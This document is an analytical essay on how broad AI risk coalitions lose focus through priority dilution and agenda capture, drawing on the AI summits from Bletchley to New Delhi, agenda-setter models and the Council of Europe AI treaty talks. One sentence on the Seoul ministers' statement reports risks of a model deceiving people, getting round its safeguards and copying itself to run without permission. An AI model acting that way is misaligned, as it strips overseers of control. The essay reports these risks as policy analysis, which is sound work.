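# Priority dilution and agenda capture in broad AI risk coalitions

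## What priority dilution and agenda capture are

Priority dilution and agenda capture are two ways a coalition can lose its focus on the concern that first brought its members together. The plainest case in AI politics is a series of international summits. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. In February 2026, 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

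Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text, alongside 61 that had not been at Bletchley. The founders had resolved in 2023 to extend their cooperation to further countries. The missing words may therefore be missing because other topics crowded out safety, because somebody pushed it aside, or because the newcomers had good reasons to want something else.

### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or lasting loss of human control over AI. An AI model that helped a small group make and spread a dangerous pathogen would pose such a risk. The worry is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

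A coalition is a set of states, companies or groups that act together on a shared text, campaign or programme while keeping their own aims. The governments that joined the Bletchley Declaration are an example, since they included the United States and China, which went on competing with each other.

Priority dilution happens when a founding concern loses attention, money or wording because other concerns join it, even if nobody intends the loss. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists five workstreams for the Paris summit of February 2025: AI public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". Safety could become part of one workstream among five without anyone arguing against it. Before the New Delhi summit, which had seven themes, Nicolas Miailhe of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect told the news site Transformer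 that he was worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley" (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*).

Agenda capture requires a member that uses its resources or procedural position to replace the shared priorities with its own. The idea comes from regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as industry co-opting regulation so that it serves private over public welfare. They also call industry participation an important part of policymaking, so a company's involvement does not by itself prove capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more critical and regards the large AI companies' hold over narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law.

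States can capture an agenda too. Abhishek Singh, co-organiser of the New Delhi summit, told Transformer that one of its goals was to present India as the world's provider of AI services. A host may reasonably promote its own industry alongside the summit's shared agenda, but it would be capturing that agenda if it used its control of the programme to push the shared items out.

Legitimate reprioritization is a change of priorities that follows from new evidence or from a fair hearing of people previously left out. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction and deskilling (people losing abilities they no longer practise) are overlooked risks of AI. If that is right, a coalition that moves some of its effort to those risks has corrected a mistake. *Brainrot* also counts think tanks, NGOs and academics, along with industry, among the groups that try to steer policy. The people who made catastrophic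 risk the founding concern were also pressing an agenda, and the fact that they arrived first does not settle whether it was the right one.

### Why coalitions broaden, and the price

Founding groups admit new members to gain legitimacy and knowledge that only others can supply. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) defines legitimacy as broadly recognised fairness, representativeness and authority. Twenty-eight governments cannot easily claim to speak for the world. New members also bring knowledge, since companies know their own models and governments in poorer countries can see effects on inequality that rich ones may miss.

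Some international bodies also decide by majority, so a committed minority needs recruits to win votes in them. The International Whaling Commission, for instance, needs three quarters of the votes cast to amend its main schedule of rules. An agreement also does little if the main sources of the harm stay outside it. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives the example of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted.

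Velasco and colleagues say that a large and diverse group can dilute a summit's focus and make agreement harder. In political science, Arild Underdal's older and blunter "law of the least ambitious program" holds that where every significant party must consent, joint action goes no further than the least enthusiastic one will accept. There is some evidence for this law in trade. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, found that the world trade system (the GATT, later the WTO) became less effective at promoting trade as it gained members, which they attribute to its practice of deciding by consensus.

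Gilligan doubts that adding members always makes an agreement shallower. Suppose eleven states, ranked from the keenest to cut pollution to the least keen, vote by simple majority on a single limit for all. If all eleven belong, the sixth state decides the limit. If only the keenest five belong, the third state decides, and the limit is stricter. But this result depends on everyone sharing one limit. Gilligan shows that when each state can take on its own level of commitment, admitting a reluctant state no longer loosens what the others do. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, add that depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are and how they are monitored. An agreement could then lose depth in one dimension and keep it in another.

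Among diplomatic agreements, a summit declaration comes about as close as any to the single-limit case, because every government endorses the same sentences. Safety pledges by individual companies, or a testing programme that a few countries run together, don't require every government to agree on one text, so broadening probably does the most harm in declarations.

### What can be displaced

When a coalition grows, it can give a subject less space in its texts, less time in its meetings, less money, and less actual work, and any of these can shrink without the others.

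Wording is the easiest to check, which is probably why so much of the argument is about declarations. Money is harder to follow. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations give no sums, so readers can't tell from them whether any government spends more or less on AI safety than before. As for the work, the international scientific report on AI safety that grew out of Bletchley was still being produced in 2026. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Britain's minister for AI and online safety looked forward to showcasing it at the New Delhi summit, whose declaration omitted the word "safety".

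The wording of summit agreements matters because a written promise gives participants at the next summit something to ask about. At Seoul in 2024, governments got companies to promise to present risk management frameworks in Paris, which Velasco and colleagues cite as an example of one summit building on another. When such wording is dropped, the work may continue for a while, but nobody is obliged to answer for it.

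To illustrate, suppose a summit has ten hours of meetings, all on safety. If it adds six topics and divides the time equally, safety's share falls to one seventh, about 14%, or roughly an hour and 26 minutes. If the summit also grows to thirty hours, safety gets a little over four hours. If it grows to seventy, safety gets its original ten hours, though still only 14% of the total. In general, with time divided equally, the old topic keeps its original hours only if total time grows by the same factor as the number of topics.

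Whether the share or the absolute amount of time matters depends on what the time is for. Experts in a working group can do as much in ten hours however many other sessions are running, so the absolute amount matters for their work. A head of government has no more hours for a programme with seven themes than for one with a single theme, so the share is the better measure of that kind of attention.

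### One clause, many members

A second illustration concerns wording. Suppose a text needs everyone's consent, and each member will accept some demanding clause with probability 0.98, independently of the rest. The chance that all *n* members accept is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- with 28 members, the number of countries at Bletchley, 0.98²⁸ ≈ 0.57, or 57%;
- with 88 members, about the length of the New Delhi list, 0.98⁸⁸ ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

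The clause is now much less likely to pass, although no member has become more hostile to it. To restore the 57% chance with 88 members, the drafters would have to soften the clause until each member's chance of refusing it fell from 2% to about 0.6%. That softening is dilution, even though no member acted in bad faith.

The assumption that governments decide independently is weak, because they watch their allies and neighbours. If the 88 moved as ten blocs, each with the same 0.98 probability, the clause would pass 82% of the time. Governments also bargain, which a fixed probability doesn't account for. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) describes how Britain held out in the 1980s against a European directive on large combustion plants, which needed unanimity. The other governments compensated Britain's former partners until Britain was alone in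 opposing the directive, and then it gave way.

Unanimity is often less strict than it looks. Underdal later narrowed the law to "pivotal" parties, those without whom an agreement is pointless, because an agreement can go ahead without the others. Nigeria and Türkiye were at Bletchley but are not on the New Delhi list, whatever the reason, and the declaration was still issued. Consensus is still common, though. In a database of international environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the working rule in 79% of cases but the formal rule in only 47%.

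They also point out that when a rule stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, unanimity protects the rule, because its strongest supporter can block its removal. The AI summits work differently because each host produces a new declaration. The Bletchley Declaration still stands, and New Zealand joined it as late as October 2024, but countries must agree to its wording again each time for it to appear in a new text. The word "catastrophic" could therefore be left out of the New Delhi text without a vote to remove it, because nobody had got it included.

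### Power over what comes up

Political scientists were interested in this sort of absence long before AI. E. E. Schattschneider made it central to his 1960 book *The Semi-Sovereign People*. The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* traces the concept of agenda-setting to that book. Schattschneider had already made much of the argument in a presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957). There he observed that a society contains far more possible conflicts than it can take up, and that its institutions let some through and stop others. This is why he wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias". He argued that whoever defines the alternatives holds the greatest power, since opponents rarely agree even on what the issue is.

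Two of Schattschneider's remarks fit coalitions closely. The first is that if Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry steps in, the fight changes no matter what Harry does, and each further arrival changes it again. The second is that the worst danger to a cause usually comes from bigger, unrelated issues that draw away the public's attention and loyalty, rather than from its declared enemies. This is very nearly a definition of priority dilution. He was writing about American party politics, and he offered all this as an unprovable way of looking at things.

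Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the insight to criticize how their colleagues studied power. Researchers such as Robert Dahl, who had studied New Haven, looked for power in decisions by examining who proposed something, who vetoed it and who won. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that people also exercise power when they maintain values and procedural rules that stop certain issues from ever reaching a decision.

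Bachrach and Baratz's best example is a citizens' commission in New Haven. It never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the same record would result if the commission were so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it might dislike. They added that people who dominate in this way may not know it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

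This makes capture hard to prove. A summit record would show no dispute over safety if every government had lost interest, but also if one government had kept the subject from coming up. The same argument applies to Bletchley, where the organisers' choice of subject and guest list kept other people's issues off the agenda, perhaps without anyone noticing. The usual remedy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making*, is to widen participation and make sure the newcomers know enough to take part. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, told Transformer that the field of AI safety had done a poor job of bringing the Global South into its conversation. If she is right, admitting those 61 countries was overdue, whatever one thinks of the declaration they then endorsed.

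## How drafting control and money change a shared agenda

Drafting control is the power to write the text that others can only accept, reject or make minor changes to. Resource asymmetry is a large difference between partners in money, staff, expertise or access. Either can let one member change a coalition's agenda without persuading the others, and political scientists have a fairly simple model of each.

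### The take-it-or-leave-it offer

If anybody may propose a budget and voters choose by majority, the median voter's preferred budget wins. But in many American towns, only a school board or an agency may put a budget to the vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) calls such a body the agenda setter. Voters can either approve its figure or reject it and get a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. They can't hold out for the figure they would prefer, because nobody is going to offer it.

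The same reasoning applies to a coalition's declaration. Suppose each text is scored from 0 to 100 by how much of it concerns catastrophic risk. If members reject the new draft, they keep their founding text, which scores 80. The pivotal member, whose consent decides whether a draft passes, prefers a score of 50 and dislikes a text more the further it is from 50. The drafter prefers a score of 10.

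1. The pivotal member compares the draft with the fallback. The fallback is 30 points from its ideal, so it accepts any draft from 20 to 80.
2. The drafter knows this and picks the point in that range closest to 10, which is 20.
3. The pivotal member likes 20 exactly as much as 80 and says yes. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that a voter who is indifferent approves. A nervous drafter could offer 21.)

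The coalition ends up with 20, although the member whose vote decided the matter wanted 50 and nobody has changed their mind about anything. With the same drafter and the same pivotal member, other fallbacks give other results:

| Fallback | Drafts the pivotal member accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 to 95 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 to 80 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 30 (the drafter leaves the fallback in place) |

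Here, a founding text that gives more weight to catastrophic risk protects the founders less, though they might expect the opposite. Raising the fallback from 60 to 80 lowers the result from 40 to 20, because the pivotal member now has more to lose by refusing. Romer and Rosenthal found the same effect in the other direction, since their setter wants to spend more. In one of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve.

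Refusing a draft can also hurt a member in ways the scale doesn't measure. Suppose the fallback is 60, but refusal also causes a public failure that the pivotal member dislikes as much as another 20 points of distance. The member will then accept anything within 30 points of its ideal, and the drafter gets 20 instead of 40. A summit host who presents a nearly finished declaration in the last days has some of this leverage, because no delegation wants to be blamed if the summit ends without one.

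### What a right to amend does

The argument so far assumes that only the drafter can propose a text. If anyone can propose amendments and the majority decides, someone will propose 50, which beats every alternative.

A single amendment can be enough to limit the drafter's power, depending on who may propose it. Suppose a member whose ideal is 90 may make one change before the final vote. If the drafter opens with 20, that member proposes 79. This wins because it is one point closer to the pivotal member's ideal of 50 than either 20 or the fallback of 80. The drafter does better to open with 50, which no amendment can beat. If a member with an ideal of 10 held the amendment right instead, it would change nothing. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015) develop a fuller model for legislatures, in which the minority party is guaranteed an amendment and both parties' leaders can also spend resources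 to build or block a majority.

The protection that Hovi and Sprinz saw in unanimity holds here only if the founding text stays in force when members reject a new draft. If rejection instead leaves the coalition with nothing on catastrophic risk, even a founder with an ideal of 90 prefers 10 to 0, and the drafter gets exactly what it wants.

The model covers a single vote with no side deals and a drafter who knows what everyone will accept. Diplomats meet repeatedly and remember earlier negotiations, so a drafter who takes as much as possible one year may do worse the next. I therefore expect real drafters to take less than the drafter in the model.

 

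Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using Oregon school boards, which needed voters' approval only for spending above a legal limit. That limit grew by 6 percent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. If boards control the agenda, districts with a low base should spend more than similar districts with a high one, because their voters face a worse fallback if they reject the board's proposal. If the median voter's preference determines spending, the base should make no difference. In a coalition, evidence of drafting control would be a text that shifts when the drafter changes but the members don't, or decisive members who sign a text while openly preferring another that nobody could propose. A text that stays near the middle of the members' stated positions, whoever drafts it, would be evidence against drafting control.

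### Paying for the work

Lobbyists in Washington spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to persuade. The evidence for bribery is thin. If Thomas Stratmann's analysis of farm bills measures vote-buying, it implies that farm groups bought votes with an extra $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites these figures and proposes instead that lobbyists mostly do work for their allies.

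A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff to work on all of them. A lobbyist specialises in one and can supply research, speeches and a count of likely votes. Some of this help, such as a finished speech, saves the legislator time that can be spent on anything. More often, the legislator's office has to contribute work too. An aide who develops an amendment with the lobbyist, for example, leaves lower-priority work undone. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, in which the donor gives more as the recipient puts in more.

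Suppose a coalition's secretariat has 100 working days, and a partner wants more attention to AI and jobs.

| Arrangement | Days on catastrophic risk | Days on jobs | Share for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 40 extra days to use freely | 84 | 56 | 60% |
| One extra day for each day on jobs, staff keep their plans | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Same offer, staff move 20 days to jobs | 40 | 120 | 25% |

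In the last row, the secretariat does a third less work on catastrophic risk because its staff accepted a good offer, though nobody there thinks the risk matters any less. Hall and Deardorff note that matched help doesn't always reduce other work, since some recipients use part of the time they gain on their other goals. But when it does, they write, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised."

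A legislator can usually turn such help down. This is harder for a secretariat that has hired people with a partner's money. In the last row, it would lose 60 of its 160 days if the partner left. Its director may then drop an idea the partner would dislike before anyone discusses it. The Garland Fund, which backed the American civil rights organisation the NAACP in the 1920s, has been accused of having roughly this effect. Few other partners can offer as much expertise and model access as AI companies. Still, safety groups also subsidise allies when they lend experts to a government, and Hall and Deardorff expect useful research to win access even for groups with no campaign money.

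Partners also differ in how much time they have. Twelve three-day meetings a year, with a day's travel either side, take one delegate 60 working days. That is about 14% of the annual staff time of a two-person organisation and just over 1% of that of a ministry team of twenty. Romer and Rosenthal suggested in a note that the time and money needed to win re-election to a school board may leave the seats to people with a "high interest" in its work. A coalition that meets this often could select its active members in a similar way.

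If money works as a subsidy, we should expect wealthy partners to help members who already agree with them, especially productive ones such as committee chairs, and mostly ignore opponents and undecided members. The members they help should then work harder on the issue without changing their stated views. A persuasion campaign would instead target undecided members, usually before a public vote with an uncertain outcome. Evidence of a subsidy is therefore more likely to appear in budgets, staff time and attendance lists than in declarations.

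### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. From 2022 to 2024, its Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. The negotiations are an example of a dispute over who may draft, but they can't show catastrophic risk losing priority, because the treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

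In September 2022 the committee set up a drafting group only for "potential Parties", meaning the states and the EU that might join the treaty. The Council of Europe secretariat's *Meeting Report* (2023) for that session attributes the wish for a smaller group to "some Delegations". *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business observer, reports that the United States proposed the group, Canada and Britain supported it, and the minutes then presented the proposal as approved although the committee had never formally agreed to it. The news outlet Euractiv, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also named the United States and said its motive was to keep countries' positions private. Euractiv's further claim that Washington pressured the secretariat over the minutes rests on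 anonymous sources.

The closed group dates from September 2022, and an attempt to open it in early 2023 failed. Civil society observers asked the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, to let them join the group or at least watch. Four member states' delegations supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) for the January session. By the ICC's account, Britain and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed and the other states agreed, so by January the idea had support beyond the United States, whoever first proposed it.

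Schneider replied that the committee had already decided, that openness did not mean opening every step, and that outside groups had contributed heavily to the preparatory work of 2019 to 2021. He promised an explanation of each change and a full meeting before and after each drafting session. Observers could propose wording at those meetings. The committee endorsed this plan and, at the same session, admitted four more organisations as observers.

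In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued that the decision conflicted with the committee's own terms of reference, and pointed out that civil society had taken part when the Council modernised its privacy convention. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reports from interviews that governments wanted speed and frank discussion, and that positions had been leaking. He also found that observers had little time to comment and could not easily consult their own members because the group's documents were confidential. Observers could suggest wording, but they had no equivalent of the amendment that rescued the result in the model.

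The largest change to the text concerned private companies. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied the treaty to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", although Statewatch wrote, incorrectly, that the first draft covered only the public sector. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, kept this wording. In the final draft, as reproduced by the Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), the full obligations cover public authorities and private actors working for them. For other companies, governments must "address risks and impacts". Hoxtell explains that each government may choose whether to apply the treaty's own obligations to those companies, but must declare its choice when ratifying.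 Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reported that a separate article on protecting public health and the environment was also removed.

The United States wanted companies left out and largely got its way, apparently more because it could refuse to sign than because the drafting was closed. Some delegations were already arguing for a focus on the public sector in September 2022, before the drafting group had met. The chair and the secretariat prepared the drafts, and the United States had no vote. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* noted that the treaty would carry less weight without the US signature. The EU wanted companies covered by default, but it gave up relatively little by conceding, since its own AI Act would bind them in Europe anyway.

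In the same negotiations, Washington argued unsuccessfully for the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits in that area. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, and the final text exempts national security. Civil society groups secured a requirement for impact assessments even though they were outside the drafting group. So Washington probably did not control the text, and the civil society groups had some influence on it.

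Neither model fully fits the companies' behaviour. The rule allowed only states and the EU into the drafting group, which shut the companies out, yet Hoxtell found that they said little and that fewer of them came to meetings after July 2023. They had seen early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them, so they had little reason to lobby. To anyone who saw only an attendance list, they would have seemed to have lost interest or run out of money.

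The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, but by November 2025 Hoxtell thought the country was highly unlikely to ratify it under the Trump administration. If the United States never ratifies, the other governments will have narrowed the treaty for a country that is not bound by it.

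## The AI summits from Bletchley to Paris, 2023 to 2025

The host of each AI summit drafts its declaration. Britain did so in November 2023, South Korea (with Britain as co-chair) in May 2024, and France (with India) in February 2025. Most of the founding members stayed throughout. The three summits are therefore a small test of how far a shared agenda depends on who writes it, although much else changed in those fifteen months, including the governments in London and Washington.

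### Bletchley

AI companies helped bring about the first summit. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Sunak announced the summit the next month and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain therefore had a national interest in the theme it chose, as later hosts had in theirs.

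Sunak's team kept the meeting small, capping attendance at 100 people, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The team invited China over the objections of hawks in the Conservative Party because it thought an agreement without China would mean much less.

The Bletchley Declaration says frontier AI could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. The signatories were especially worried about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in light of it, including tools for safety testing.

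Before the Bletchley declaration comes to frontier AI, it covers fairness, bias, privacy and data protection, and calls all of these issues "critically important". It also mentions food security, the digital divide and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The founders reserved the programme of joint work for frontier risk, but a later host who wanted a broader programme could find most of the topics in the declaration.

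On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French start-up Mistral. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement to cooperate on testing new models.

The summit also chose the next two hosts. South Korea would co-host a virtual meeting within six months and France would hold the next in-person summit, as Chambers reported in *Technology Record* that November. The declaration refers to "future international AI Safety Summits" but contains no rule about what a future host must keep on the programme, so the founders gave France the next full summit without attaching any public condition.

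### Seoul

The second summit, held on 21 and 22 May 2024, nine months before Paris, was called the AI Seoul Summit, without "Safety" in the name. Its leaders declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be "interrelated goals". The leaders who signed that declaration came from the same ten countries, along with the EU, that had met on the second day at Bletchley, so the group went from one headline theme to three without adding any members.

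The wording on safety became more exact at Seoul, even though the agenda also covered innovation and inclusivity. The ministers' statement, in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two kinds of severe risk in some detail. A model might give real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying itself and continuing to run without permission. Of the thirteen paragraphs under the three themes, six concern safety, four innovation and three inclusivity.

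Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories, while Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement. China did attend, and the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says the Chinese delegation took part in the safety discussions.

Participants at the Seoul summit also made two promises that were due by the Paris summit. Sixteen companies each pledged to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which they would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary. Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

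The ministers' promise mattered to the companies' promise because, without government thresholds, each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, and outsiders can check only whether it follows its own rule. But the ministers' wording was weak. It expressed an ambition to develop proposals without obliging governments to adopt them, and it put no country in charge of the work. France, the United States and Britain all signed the statement.

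### How France rebuilt the agenda

The Seoul texts of May 2024 already use the new name, "AI Action Summit", for the next meeting. Two months later, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that France had "deprioritized" the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley to make room for its own vision of AI governance, based on openness and innovation.

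The French case rested largely on a report by a government-appointed commission on AI, led by Anne Bouverot, who also organised the summit. By Pouget's account, the commission largely dismissed the extreme risks as hype and suggested that they served to justify barriers to entry. Rules for powerful models are expensive to follow, and if they keep newcomers out, AI development stays with the companies that already dominate it, most of them American. The commission's example was a US rule that made providers of computing power report foreign customers who trained powerful models. It saw the rule as a way to slow foreign developers and spy on them. Pouget notes that Washington had also imposed reporting requirements on American AI companies.

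The commission wanted more attention for other dangers: concentrated power over AI, disruption at work, and the loss of languages and cultures. These concerns are real, and a government can hold them sincerely without owning an AI company. Still, a safety rule that protects incumbents may also address a real danger, so the argument about barriers to entry doesn't show how large that danger is. Pouget thought reasonable people could disagree about its size. He advised France to offer its own answer to the risks rather than just deny them, and warned that going back on earlier agreements would antagonise its allies.

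Safety shared one of the summit's five tracks with trust, and *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) calls that track simply "trust in AI". The pairing changed both safety's share of the programme and its purpose. People who worry about catastrophic risk want safety for its own sake, even when it slows adoption, but the trust heading made it a way to encourage adoption. French president Emmanuel Macron used the same reasoning in his closing speech, arguing that regulation was necessary because people would otherwise reject AI as unreliable (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

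France involved others in preparing the summit. A working group on governance met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Its subjects included safety frameworks, technical standards and ethics guidelines. The organisers also held a public consultation. The summit was larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries.

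### The Paris statement

By 30 January 2025, eleven days before the Paris summit opened, its organisers had a nearly complete text. Transformer's *Leaked* printed the draft from that date, titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". In its one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and pledge to keep working on transparency and on risks to information integrity (roughly, the spread of false or manipulated content). The draft does not mention weapons, loss of control or the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had promised to work on.

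Experts criticized it at once. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's later article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

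The criticism had no visible effect. The version that EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs from the leaked draft in one sentence on governance. The safety paragraph is identical in the leaked draft, the 7 February version and the final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories. Governments may have bargained over the text before 30 January, but after that date they could in practice only approve it or turn it down, like Romer and Rosenthal's voters.

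The final statement also clearly reflects French interests. It favours open AI models and warns against market concentration, both of which Pouget had identified as French priorities the previous summer. Its practical outcomes were a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's use of energy and a network of observatories on jobs.

Safety was discussed in Paris during the summit, but mostly away from the main stage. The first full edition of the international scientific report had come out a week or two earlier. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that it was discussed in a back room, and that companies' safety frameworks and new security threats were discussed in hastily arranged sessions in hotels around the city. Ó hÉigeartaigh works on existential risk and came to Paris hoping for more, so he was not a neutral observer, but Laura Caroli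 of CSIS gives much the same picture. She found that none of the companies presented a safety framework at the official event, preferring to show new products, and that there was lively discussion of frontier risks at the hundred or so side events.

A topic can get a smaller share of a summit's attention and still get more attention in total. Specialists probably spent more hours on frontier risk in Paris than 100 people could have at Bletchley. But heads of government were elsewhere, and the series was originally meant to put the subject in front of them.

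### The two promises that fell due

The deadline for the companies was 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of their pledge. It gave six of them an F, and its best grade was a B- for Anthropic. The ten included Meta, xAI and Mistral, the host country's leading AI company. Caroli, however, wrote that many of the signatories had complied. The two assessments differ partly over what counts as compliance, since a company can publish a framework and still leave its thresholds vague.

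Some of the companies did publish their frameworks, but late. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta and xAI but not Mistral. By then twenty companies had signed the pledge. The frameworks also vary in quality. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, notes that those of Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of concentrating on catastrophic ones.

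The governments did worse. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, no proposals for any and no new date. This is roughly what one would expect from Gilligan's distinction between shared and individual commitments. Anthropic could publish a framework whatever Mistral did, and a watchdog could grade each company by name. The thresholds needed a common text, but the ministers had assigned nobody to write it, and nobody in particular had to explain why it was missing. France controlled the summit's programme, but Britain and the United States could still have drafted their own proposals in the preceding nine months.

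### Who was disappointed and who was pleased

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In the statement quoted by Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, he wanted the next summit to address the economic transition and the need for democracies to keep their lead in AI, as well as the risks. As an American AI company, Anthropic arguably gains from making the democracies' lead a priority.

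Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, considered the declaration a step backwards. His institute had urged countries not to sign it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had chaired the scientific report, discussed the risks of the most powerful models at the side events, where Caroli found him "omnipresent".

People concerned with AI's present harms were not satisfied either. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not adequately address real-world harms or the inequalities that keep smaller countries from sharing in AI. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique liked the energy observatory but thought that on fundamental rights the signatories had only agreed to keep talking. Like Underdal, she blamed weak wording on the number of countries that had to agree. These complaints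 count against the flattering account that Paris shifted attention from speculative harms to actual ones. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience, discussion of present harms was muted too. Investment and innovation got most of the attention, and Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion for AI in France.

Others approved of the change. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called it a "welcome shift" away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and work, though they judged the summit as a whole a missed opportunity. MacCarthy (2025) approved more strongly in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, arguing that fears of losing control of AI are far-fetched and had distracted governments from urgent risks.

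MacCarthy's list of urgent risks begins with people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons without expert training, and it also includes cyberattacks. He wants public institutes to test models for these dangers before release. These risks are half of the Bletchley agenda, arguably the half with more agreement behind it, and he objects only to the part about loss of control. The Paris statement leaves out weapons as well as loss of control, so it doesn't give him what he wants. Seoul's seven paragraphs on innovation and inclusivity also contradict his claim that the summit pursued safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns".

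### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

Fifty-eight states signed the Paris statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which all attended the Bletchley summit, are also missing from the list, although their absence alone doesn't show that they refused.

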